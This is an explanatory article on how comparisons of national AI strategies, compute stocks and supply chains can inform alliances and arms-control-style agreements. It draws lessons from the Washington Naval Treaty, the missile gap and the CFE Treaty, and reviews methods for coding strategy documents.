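# How Comparing National AI Strategies and Infrastructure Can Inform International Agreements and Alliances

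## What is compared, and which decisions it can serve

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Germany published one of the first in 2018, and dozens of countries have followed. Researchers compare these plans along with what lies behind them: the chips a country holds, the data centres on its soil, the models its companies and universities train, and the laws that apply to them. Governments could use such comparisons for three purposes, and a comparison that serves one well can be nearly useless for another. Two rivals may want to limit something, in which case they need to know how much of it each has. Allies may want to share out an investment, and need to know which of them is good at what. States that regulate AI differently still trade with each other, so each needs to know what the other's law requires.

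### From a chip design to a running model

Analysts use the term "AI stack" for the layers an AI system depends on: energy, chips, data centres, data, models and applications. Apertus 1.5, a pair of language models that also take in images and sound, shows how these layers fit together. A group of Swiss public institutions released the models in October 2026. The paper *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents the work in unusual detail, including the power draw of the chips.

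Those chips are GH200s, which the American company Nvidia designs but does not manufacture. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. TSMC needs high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, as well as extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The American company HPE supplied Alps, the supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre that houses the chips. Alps has 10,752 GH200s, according to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first generation of the models.

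From there on, the chain is mostly Swiss. Hydropower runs the machine and lake water cools it. The team gathered openly available text, images and recordings, leaving out web pages whose owners had opted out of crawling. It trained the models, adjusted them to follow instructions, and posted them for download under a permissive licence. A ministry or a hospital can now run Apertus on its own computers without depending on a model vendor, but it still needs chips, and the next generation of the model will need more of them.

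Apertus is an example of sovereign AI, a term for government-backed efforts to gain more control over AI infrastructure, models or data and depend less on foreign suppliers. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the arrival of Alps prompted the project, and keeping control over AI systems was one of its central aims. Chatham House, the London policy institute, defines sovereign AI differently, as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. A country might achieve this with a good deal of imported technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, prefers the term "partial sovereignty" because real stacks mix domestic and foreign parts, as the Swiss one does.

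A foreign government can interrupt such a chain with an export control, a rule that requires a government licence to sell certain goods or services to certain countries or buyers. The United States has applied such rules to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. The US and several allies also control the lithography machines and chip components that China would need to make its own advanced AI chips.

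All this hardware supplies compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Chips differ greatly in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total rated speed. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second, taken from its specification sheet, by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

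A training run is the computation that produces a model. Its size is measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), not by their speed. A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The larger of the first Apertus models had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developers put the total at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and thought the run could be completed in about 90 days on 4,096 chips.

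At their rated 16-bit speed, the same chips could have performed more than four times as many operations in those 90 days. Such a gap is normal because chips wait for data and for one another, jobs fail and restart, and on Alps a power cap keeps each chip below its specification. Xu and colleagues measured speeds between a fifth and a third of the rated speed in the main training stages of Apertus 1.5. A count of chips can therefore be used to estimate only the most a country could have trained.

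### Four kinds of evidence

Government announcements are the easiest evidence to collect. Chatham House worked mainly from strategies and policy documents, which it checked against interviews and workshops with people building sovereign AI. From stated plans, a diplomat can learn which governments want the same thing. Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, for example, all back models in their own or their region's languages, and might share the work. But a diplomat can't tell from plans how far a country has got. Saudi Arabia's state-owned company HUMAIN emphasises independence from both American and Chinese AI, but Chatham House also found that Huawei's cloud business supports the Saudi government's use of the cloud.

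Physical capacity means a country's chips, data centres and power supply. Oxford researchers counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only 24 of those countries had facilities for training models. Such a count can show whether a training run of a given size could take place in a country, but not who controls the machines.

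Comparing countries' dependence on foreign suppliers requires evidence that tends to be found in contracts and corporate law. When Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 became partners in 2024, G42 kept ownership of the physical infrastructure and Microsoft took operational control. A map of data centres would show the facilities as Emirati, but in a crisis the division of control would matter more than their location. Law can also separate control from location without any contract between governments. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, including data stored abroad.

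A government can also remain dependent after buying a product meant to end its dependence. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey of "sovereign" products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, concludes that they increase domestic control over some things but often rearrange the buyer's dependence. Governments can use this kind of evidence to identify who could cut a country off or demand its data, but whether they ever would is a political judgement.

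The remaining kind is the rules in force, such as the European Union's AI Act, China's registration regime for algorithms, and the laws of individual American states. Comparing these rules can show what a developer must disclose before selling a model in a given market, but not whether anyone complies. The Apertus team, working outside the EU, published a summary of its training data on the European Commission's template and voluntarily published a document on transparency and copyright under the EU's code of practice. Xu and colleagues note that the team does not claim in either document that the project has met any obligation. Someone who compared only the texts of laws would learn that such documents exist and why, but would need a regulator or a court to determine whether they suffice.

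### How accurate is accurate enough

The accuracy a comparison needs depends on what a mistake would cost, and on whether any of the countries gains by misleading the others.

Among allies both worries are fairly mild. If several friendly governments want to build a shared data centre and must choose between a country with cheap electricity and one with more engineers, a rough ranking is enough. Even if an estimate of chip stocks is off by half, the ranking may well stay the same. If the error does change the ranking, the partners lose some money and choose better next time. Liu (2026), at Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that middle powers (countries that cannot match the United States or China but want a say in AI) gain more from partnerships built on complementary strengths than from pursuing independence. To form such a partnership, each government needs to know what the others do well,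 but it hardly needs precise figures.

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, goes further and recommends that governments map their dependencies layer by layer, then diversify suppliers and partners where they are most exposed. Brookings's donors include TSMC and four large American technology companies, which is relevant because the report favours interdependence. However, Chatham House also concludes that no country can be self-sufficient in AI. Some governments have drawn similar distinctions in their own planning. The United Kingdom's AI action plan sorts compute into three tiers: publicly owned or allocated, privately owned but in the country, and abroad through foreign partners. A Canadian government white paper of November 2025 warned that a foreign state's legal claim over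 data stored in Canada would put the country's control of that data at risk. Both documents show officials using evidence about dependence for domestic planning, which is different from using it to choose an ally.

Dealings between states with different rules require a different kind of precision. A Korean company that wants to sell a model in France has to know which systems each law covers, from what date, and whether a document that satisfies one regulator will satisfy the other. A ranking of countries by regulatory strictness would not help it. For such decisions, misreading a definition can do more damage than getting a chip count wrong by a factor of two. Governments can narrow the differences by testing together, as Singapore's AI Safety Institute is trying to do with its counterparts, but they must first make sure they mean the same thing by "test".

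Rivals need the most from a comparison. An agreement between them to limit AI chips or training would probably start with a baseline declaration, in which each state says what it holds. The other parties would then verify its later compliance against that declaration. Each party has a motive to understate its own holdings and to suspect the other's figures, so even a good estimate by a neutral expert is not enough unless both sides accept it.

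The best public estimates fall short of this. For most chips, Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If a treaty capped each side at one million H100e and an outside estimate put a country exactly at the cap, the true figure could be 670,000 or 1.5 million, so the estimate couldn't show whether the country was complying. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, with Epoch AI estimating that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute. Estimates of China's overall share also differ. CSET puts it at 15% of the world's compute, while Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview puts it at about 10% of the compute sold since 2022. Both figures place China far behind the United States, which may be all an investor wants to know. Such estimates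 are still of some use to a negotiator, because a declaration far outside the plausible range would invite questions.

Using H100e as the unit is a further difficulty because it measures neither memory nor the links between chips. Both matter for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The same overview reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Under a cap written in H100e, two countries with equal totals could therefore do quite different amounts of work.

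Rivals might also agree to less demanding confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. A hotline doesn't require either side to count anything. Advance notice of large training runs requires a threshold and a shared way of calculating FLOP, but neither side has to reveal how many chips it owns.

### What a country ranking hides

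The most familiar comparison is the composite ranking, which combines many indicators into one score per country. Chatham House reproduces ranks from the 2024 Global AI Index, which scores 83 countries on implementation, innovation and investment. Beside each rank, its table marks the country's reasons for pursuing sovereign AI, such as national security or economic growth. The table shows how strong a country is overall and what it wants, but not which layers of the stack it holds. Tanner and colleagues provide a chart of the layers in which each country leads.

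| Country | Overall rank, from Chatham House | Layers in which it leads, from Tanner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | All except physical inputs (minerals, energy, water) |
| China | 2nd | All |
| Singapore | 3rd | Human and institutional capacity |
| South Korea | 6th | Chips, networks, applications |
| Japan | 11th | Chips, digital infrastructure, networks, software and technical standards |
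| Taiwan | Not in the table | Chips |

Singapore ranks eight places above Japan, yet a government worried about its chip supply has more to discuss with Japan, which makes some of the equipment that chip factories need. Taiwan and the Netherlands are not ranked, since Chatham House selected countries for the variety of their AI capacity and for having a relevant national plan. Anyone who used the table to decide whom to invite to a negotiation about chips would therefore leave out Taiwan, where TSMC is based, and the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

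Composite scores can mislead because they are essentially weighted averages, so strength in one layer makes up for weakness in another. A hypothetical country that scores 90 out of 100 on nine of ten equally weighted layers and zero on the tenth, chips, would average 81, ahead of a country that scores 75 on everything. But without chips the other nine layers produce very little, and a foreign supplier who knows this can ask a high price.

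Counting the layers in which a country leads is an improvement, but it doesn't measure how much leverage each lead gives. Tanner and colleagues class both Taiwan and Luxembourg as "layer specialists" because each leads in one layer (Luxembourg's is human and institutional capacity), but only Taiwan could bring the world's production of AI chips nearly to a halt. Their chart shows China leading in every layer, with a note that its lead in chips rests on design. Yet chips are where Washington has something to bargain with, because export controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC and about a third of China's compute may have been smuggled in. The chart shows the European Union leading in everything except chips, although the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines is Dutch. The categories also involve a good deal of judgement. South Korea, for example, is a specialist in the report's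 opening list but a broader "stack builder" in its chart.

Another of their tables would be more useful to a negotiator. It lists where supply is concentrated in each layer. For chips, these places are the United States (design), Taiwan (advanced fabrication), South Korea (memory and packaging), the Netherlands and Japan (equipment) and China (older types of chip). The table contains no scores, so a country's strength in data or talent cannot offset its need for Dutch chipmaking machines.

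## Earlier arms agreements built on counts of national forces

Rival governments have negotiated over counts of each other's weapons for about a century, with mixed results. Their record suggests some of what a count of AI chips would need before two rivals could base an agreement on it.

### Battleships by the ton

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), better known as the Washington Naval Treaty. It stopped a race to build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). These ships were convenient to limit because navies considered them decisive, each took years to build, and nobody could hide one. But they varied greatly in size, and a limit on their number would have encouraged everyone to build very large ones, so the negotiators limited tonnage instead.

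The parties still had to agree on what to weigh. A ship's displacement is the weight of the ship and everything in it, so it changes whenever the crew takes on fuel. American battleships needed a great deal of fuel to cross the Pacific, while Italian ones could stay in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, the Americans would have had to give up guns or armour to keep their range. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, describes the compromise, which was called standard displacement. This was the weight of the ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition, food and fresh water aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers, a condition in which no ship ever went to sea. An American ship was still somewhat weaker than an Italian one of the same official tonnage, but by less than if fuel had counted. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the new unit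 did not apply to ships already completed, which kept the tonnage that their own navies had given them.

The treaty capped capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The first three figures give the ratio of 5:5:3, which resulted from bargaining as much as from counting ships. The Americans had based their proposal on the fleets that existed or were under construction, but Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. Japan accepted partly because the head of its delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan's interests, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan also obtained a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, and kept the new battleship *Mutsu*,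 which the Americans had wanted scrapped. To offset the *Mutsu*, the treaty allowed the United States to finish two more battleships and the British to build two new ones, and named the older ships that each would then have to dispose of.

The count left out much of naval power. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons each, but a navy could build as many as it liked, and the total tonnage of destroyers and submarines was unlimited. Aircraft carriers had their own ceiling, but it originally covered only those above 10,000 tons. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows that the London treaty of 1930 closed that gap by redefining a carrier as a ship built to carry aircraft, whatever its displacement. Tonnage also did not measure the quality of a ship's guns or crew.

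The treaty also did not provide for inspectors. A foreign attaché could count the ships in a harbour but could hardly tell how much they weighed, and Naval Gazing reports extensive cheating on tonnage, with Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers probably the worst case. The arrangement depended on all the main powers preferring it to an arms race, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

### The missile gap

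In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies had to count Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that they could not see. They had already misjudged the number of Soviet bombers. At an air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers overhead. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, and estimated from the factory's size how many more it could build. According to the official estimate for 1956, the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then noticed from the tail numbers that the factory seemed to be making Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

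Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on what happened next. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. The agencies dropped their bomber forecast but kept the figure of 500, now predicting that the Soviet Union would have that many missiles by the end of 1962. They revised the forecast several times. The version they approved in February 1960 appears below, with the number of launchers that later analysis established.

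| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' joint estimate | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force estimate | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

When they made this forecast, the agencies had not conclusively identified any operational launch site outside the Soviet test range. They had evidence of missile tests and rough estimates of what factories could produce. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had also announced in February 1959 that mass production had begun, and CIA analysts believed him. Because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, they inferred that it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Moscow was waiting for a smaller successor.

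The military services' own interests also affected the figures. The Air Force, which wanted a large missile force, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. By August 1960 their forecasts of Soviet missiles for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700, and the joint estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The comparison was also lopsided because it set the missiles the United States had scheduled against those the Soviet Union might conceivably build.

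There was a good clue that the estimates were too high. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated from American experience that deploying 500 missiles would have required as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of activity on that scale. But U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the missiles could have been in the areas they hadn't covered.

Satellites largely settled the question of how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The first fully successful satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told his British and American handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing. The agencies' revised estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet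 force that September at 10 to 25 launchers. By then American intelligence had good coverage of more than half of the territory where missiles were most likely to be. Air Force intelligence still dissented, putting the mid-1961 figure at about 50. The new joint forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, which turned out to be about right.

The error had consequences in the meantime. After the Soviet test and Sputnik, Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, although it is hard to say how many it would have funded anyway. Senators, including John F. Kennedy, used the supposed gap to attack President Eisenhower's defence policy. The controversy also led to the U-2 flight that the Soviet Union shot down in May 1960. The shootdown ended the flights over Soviet territory, depriving the United States of one of its best sources of intelligence. The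 United States was probably ahead throughout this time, from 1959 according to Bird and Bird, and certainly by 1961. The corrected estimate gave officials a firmer basis for buying weapons in 1962 and 1963, and it exposed Khrushchev's bluff during the Berlin crisis.

Khrushchev overstated the Soviet Union's weapons, as a government may do when it wants to frighten its rivals. Negotiators normally worry that the other side is hiding weapons.

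### From counting soldiers to counting tanks

In October 1973 NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on cutting their forces in Central Europe. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes the dispute over numbers that helped stall them. The West wanted each alliance to come down to about 700,000 ground troops across the two Germanies, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Benelux countries. It estimated that the Pact had 925,000 there and NATO 777,000. The East presented no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 of its own ground troops. That December the West raised its estimate of the same troops to more than 960,000.

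The difference determined what each side would have to give up. The Pact needed to withdraw 105,000 soldiers by the Eastern figure and more than 260,000 by the Western one. In 1978 the East agreed to an equal ceiling of 700,000 on condition that the West accept its data. Both sides updated their numbers in 1980 and remained about 150,000 apart.

Different counting rules may explain some of the gap. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted everyone doing a job normally done by ground forces. A soldier who spent the year on a building site might therefore be in the Western total but not the Eastern one. Western diplomats proposed comparing the figures division by division, but the East saw this as a way to extract military secrets, much as Moscow had seen the inspections the West wanted before the 1963 test-ban treaty.

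Neither side badly needed a treaty. Brady writes that the United States had entered the talks partly to hold off a Senate campaign to bring American troops home, while the Soviet Union had joined in exchange for a separate conference on European security. Both could therefore tolerate ending up in an argument about data. A CIA paper records that the United States considered postponing agreement on numbers if the Soviet Union accepted verifiable cuts. By 1986, the West had stopped insisting on agreed numbers before the first reductions, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1986). The talks still ended in 1989 without a treaty.

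New negotiations on conventional forces opened that March. In January the Pact had published figures showing rough parity with NATO, which NATO disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reported that a senior European diplomat did not expect the figures to be crucial, because NATO now cared more about agreeing on limits and ways to verify them than about a statistical baseline. With an equal ceiling, each side can check whether the other is below it even if they never agreed on the other's starting numbers.

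Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris in November 1990. It limited five kinds of equipment in the area between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, but set no limits on soldiers. *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, part of a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, explains that negotiators could not settle whether to count reservists, naval infantry or troops in transit. American officials also thought that counting people might be impossible during large reorganisations.

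| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance | Warsaw Pact's declared holdings | NATO's declared holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

Negotiators also had to define which equipment counted. NATO wanted to count every aircraft that could deliver munitions, whatever its assigned role. The Soviet Union wanted to exclude interceptors and trainers, but NATO feared that this would create a legal way to hide aircraft from the count. Land-based naval aircraft were so difficult to agree on that negotiators moved them to a separate declaration, with a limit of 430 for each alliance.

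The day before the signing, every state gave the others detailed books of data. According to FAS, the books included the chain of command and each unit's equipment and location. The declarations also determined where inspectors could go. If a state declared that a unit held equipment limited by the agreement, it had to admit inspectors to that unit's site, up to a quota. Inspectors could ask to see other places, but the host could refuse.

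The data caused a crisis almost immediately. The Soviet Union had declared 71,645 items, and American officials told President George H. W. Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 were missing from the declaration. Soviet diplomats replied that the army had sent much of this equipment beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply, and had destroyed, exported or converted some of the rest. According to FAS, the Soviet foreign minister had sent Washington figures in October showing that Soviet tanks in the treaty area had fallen from 41,580 in July 1988 to 24,898 in August 1990. The total was 20,694 in the November declaration. In January 1991 American intelligence cut its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 to 3,000 items, and the issue faded.

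A dispute over a much smaller quantity of equipment delayed the treaty for longer. The Soviet High Command had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and said their weapons no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. Bush refused to submit the treaty to the Senate until Moscow agreed in June 1991 to count them. Moscow also promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals, and to leave enough evidence of this to be visible by satellite.

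The gap that Washington first thought it had found was more than a quarter of what the Soviet Union declared, compared with about a fifth for the disputed troops in Vienna. Yet the two governments resolved the larger gap in about two months. They had agreed on what counted as a tank, and the Soviet figures were detailed enough for American analysts to check against their own intelligence. Inspections had not begun, but each government knew that inspectors would eventually visit its declared sites, so a false declaration was risky.

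The governments also wanted the treaty. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* attributes the agreement mainly to the reforms of Mikhail Gorbachev, who was willing to overrule his own General Staff. That willingness may have mattered more than the inspection rules, which a hostile General Staff could have obstructed. In its first decade the treaty removed more than 60,000 major weapons, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, and states carried out almost 4,000 inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, when it no longer thought the treaty served its interests.

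### How far the comparison extends to chips

People who look to arms control for lessons about AI have mostly looked at nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw this comparison. She concludes that it can be valuable even though the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warns against past mistakes and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That seems right for general policy thinking, but a negotiator who wants to borrow the method of counting needs the two technologies to be more alike.

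Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are physical objects that few suppliers can make, so they give governments a means of control that software and data do not. In one of the reviewed works, Mauricio Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than the nuclear verification states have managed before, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Chips are easier to measure than warships in one respect, because a chip's rated speed is on its specification sheet, whereas a foreign navy could only guess at a cruiser's true weight.

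AI chips emit no radiation, so a hidden stock is harder to detect than uranium. The kind of satellite that found Soviet launch sites could find a large data centre, but its photographs would not show how many chips were inside or what they were used for. Their use matters because chips, unlike tanks, can switch between civilian and military work, such as running a hospital's software and training a military model. Hatz describes a study of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that concludes an AI agreement would need some technical means of telling permitted systems from restricted ones.

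AI chips would be harder for governments to declare than the equipment they reported in 1990, which belonged to their own armed forces. Companies own most AI chips, and some of the chips in China were smuggled in, so even an honest government might not know what to declare. Location also matters less for chips than it did for tanks. A tank beyond the Urals was no immediate threat to West Germany, but a company can rent chips on another continent and use them within minutes. A cap on the chips inside a country's borders would therefore miss some of the compute that country can use.

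The figures would also go out of date quickly. Under the Washington treaty, a navy could normally replace a capital ship only after 20 years, so a list of battleships stayed useful for years. The world's supply of AI compute recently more than doubled in a single year, so a declaration could be badly wrong within months. Trained models create another problem, for which Hatz finds no direct nuclear parallel. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), other people can run the model without owning the chips that trained it, and a limit on chips would come too late to stop them.

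The political conditions behind earlier arms agreements may be the hardest part to reproduce for AI. Hatz cites work by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They also conclude that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. Hatz also finds that governments share no view of AI's dangers comparable to the alarm that followed Hiroshima.

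China has perhaps 10 to 15% of the world's compute, so a freeze at present levels could look to Beijing like another Baruch Plan. Equal ceilings would require the United States to give up most of its lead, either by retiring chips or by waiting for China to catch up. Better figures would make the size of that concession clearer to both governments, but wouldn't make either more willing to accept it. In 1922 Japan agreed to the smaller fleet partly because it got a freeze on American bases in return, and an agreement on chips would probably also need a concession on something other than chips.

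## Comparing national AI strategy documents

Negotiators need to know what another government wants before they can find a concession that a rival would accept or a project that an ally would help pay for. National AI strategies are a convenient source, because governments write them partly to explain themselves to outsiders. Researchers have compared dozens of these documents at a time and found a great deal of agreement, at least in what governments say.

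### Turning texts into data

A researcher first has to decide which documents to include. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) searched for strategies from 205 states and found that 95 had published one. It counted only documents that dealt exclusively with AI and covered a whole country, which ruled out general digital strategies and plans for a single sector, such as the Canadian military's. It then excluded strategies that were unavailable or not in English, added updated editions, and ended up with 74.

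The next step is to write a codebook, a list of attributes to look for. Faveri and Bhasin built theirs by reading the strategies and noting which goals, methods and principles kept coming up. They then reread every document and marked each attribute 1 if present and 0 if absent, copying out the passage that justified each 1. In Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, new university courses and training grants counted as support for AI research.

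| Attribute | Strategies containing it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Agreement of this kind does not always help a diplomat. Fifty-nine strategies aim for leadership in AI. Some, such as Kenya's, aim for regional leadership, but many of these countries want to attract the same investors and researchers, so their shared goal makes them competitors. A score of 1 also records only that a strategy mentions a subject, so one sentence about ethics counts as much as a funded programme.

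*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) reports national security as an objective in 45% of strategies, compared with about 20% in Faveri and Bhasin's sample. The two projects used different samples and codebooks, and Faveri and Bhasin's definition excludes military strategies, where one would expect security to appear. They note that countries may address security elsewhere, so a low count is weak evidence that governments don't care about it.

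Language can also distort a sample. Faveri and Bhasin had to exclude 11 strategies that were not in English. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), which compares Gulf countries' strategies, uses its own glossary of AI terms in English and Arabic. It combines a codebook with a statistic called TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's frequency in one document by a measure of its rarity across the whole collection. A word like "data" scores low because every strategy uses it, while a word scores high if only one government uses it often.

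Researchers can also use software to find themes without a codebook. In a common kind of topic model, each topic is a set of words with probabilities, and each document is a mixture of topics. The software estimates which topics and mixtures best fit the texts, and the researcher names the topics. J.P. Singh leads a team at George Mason University that analyzes national strategies this way, and he describes the results in Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance*. EU countries clustered around trying to balance competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, and Latin American countries around building on existing digital infrastructure. Spain appeared in both groups, while the United States and China each stood alone. Spain might be a good go-between for the two regions, although similar vocabulary doesn't show that either would want one.

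### How the weights can choose the partner

Once researchers have coded the documents, each country is a row of numbers, and they can calculate how far apart two rows are. One common measure is the weighted squared distance. For each attribute, the analyst takes the difference between the two countries' codes, squares it, and multiplies it by a weight that expresses how much the attribute matters. The distance is the sum of the results. Take three imaginary countries:

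| Country | Infrastructure | Regulation | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If every attribute has a weight of 1, the distance between A and B is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and the distance between A and C is 1 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.25, so A's nearest neighbour is C. If the analyst instead gives infrastructure a weight of 3, the distance between A and C rises to 3 + 0 + 0.25 = 3.25. The distance between A and B stays at 2 because they have the same code for infrastructure, so A's nearest neighbour is now B. The switch happens when the weight on infrastructure passes 1.75. The strategies are the same in both cases, so the change of partner comes entirely from the analyst's weights.

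Equal weights are also a judgement about what matters, so they do not avoid the problem. An analyst can change the weights by accident, since splitting regulation into four attributes gives it four times the influence. It is safer to repeat the calculation with several sets of weights and trust only the pairings that appear every time. The most similar country may also not be the best partner. If middle powers gain most from complementary strengths, as Liu argues, a country with engineers but little electricity should look for a partner whose row differs from its own.

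Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, made an early attempt at grouping countries for the Brookings Institution. They examined 34 countries, half the number that had published a strategy by the end of 2022 on Faveri and Bhasin's count. They compared six attributes:

- data management
- the management of algorithms
- AI governance
- the development of skills and research capacity
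- the industries a country wanted to support
- the public services it wanted to improve

Each attribute had several components, which for algorithms were ethics, bias, transparency and trust. The researchers recorded which components each strategy discussed. They then defined a high, a medium and a low profile for each attribute and grouped each country under the closest one. For algorithms, the high profile included all four components, the medium profile only bias and transparency, and the low profile none. Such labels can be unreliable, because a strategy that discussed only ethics and transparency would differ from each profile in exactly two components and could go into any group.

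The United States scored high on all six attributes and Canada scored low on all six, although Canada published what is widely regarded as the first national AI strategy, in 2017. Only three pairs of countries had identical profiles: Belgium and the United Kingdom, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. Exact matches were unsurprisingly rare, since six attributes with three levels each allow 729 different profiles. The matches are also of limited use in choosing allies. France and Serbia share a profile, but France is home to Mistral, Europe's leading developer of language models, so a government seeking a partner to train a language model would be unlikely to consider Serbia a substitute.

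Denford and colleagues concluded that many countries did not group as one might expect, with the United States and Canada, neighbours and allies, at opposite ends. They suggested that governments could use the groups to find allies to learn from and identify their closest competitors. They also thought that China, India and Japan were mainly interested in the promise of AI, while others, above all the United States, were more worried about its dangers. This contrast fits their own coding poorly, because they had put China in the high group for governance and India in the high group for algorithms. They also contradict themselves on Canada, placing it in the low group for algorithms and then writing that they were surprised it was not in that group.

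Denford and colleagues then compared the groups' scores on the Global AI Index. Countries with few plans for AI in public services tended to score lower on research, commercial activity and government strategy, from which the researchers inferred that governments should lead the way in adopting AI. The correlation doesn't establish that, because countries with strong AI sectors may write fuller plans. The index's score for government strategy also partly reflects national strategies, which makes the comparison partly circular.

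National AI strategies can leave out a lot, as their treatment of defence shows. No country named defence among the industries in which it would deploy AI, although some, including the United States, listed it among public services. Yet the US Department of Defense accounted for about 85% of federal spending on AI in 2022. The analysis is now mostly of historical interest, because most major economies have since updated their strategies or begun to, and the new versions give more space to compute and control over data.

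### Common ground among international organisations

*Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, December 2024) studied international organisations instead of individual countries. The paper, from the AI and Geopolitics Project (AIxGeo) at Cambridge's Bennett School, analysed 714 documents from 2016 to March 2024. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, supplied 363 of them, NATO 145, the World Trade Organization (WTO) 143 and the United Nations 63.

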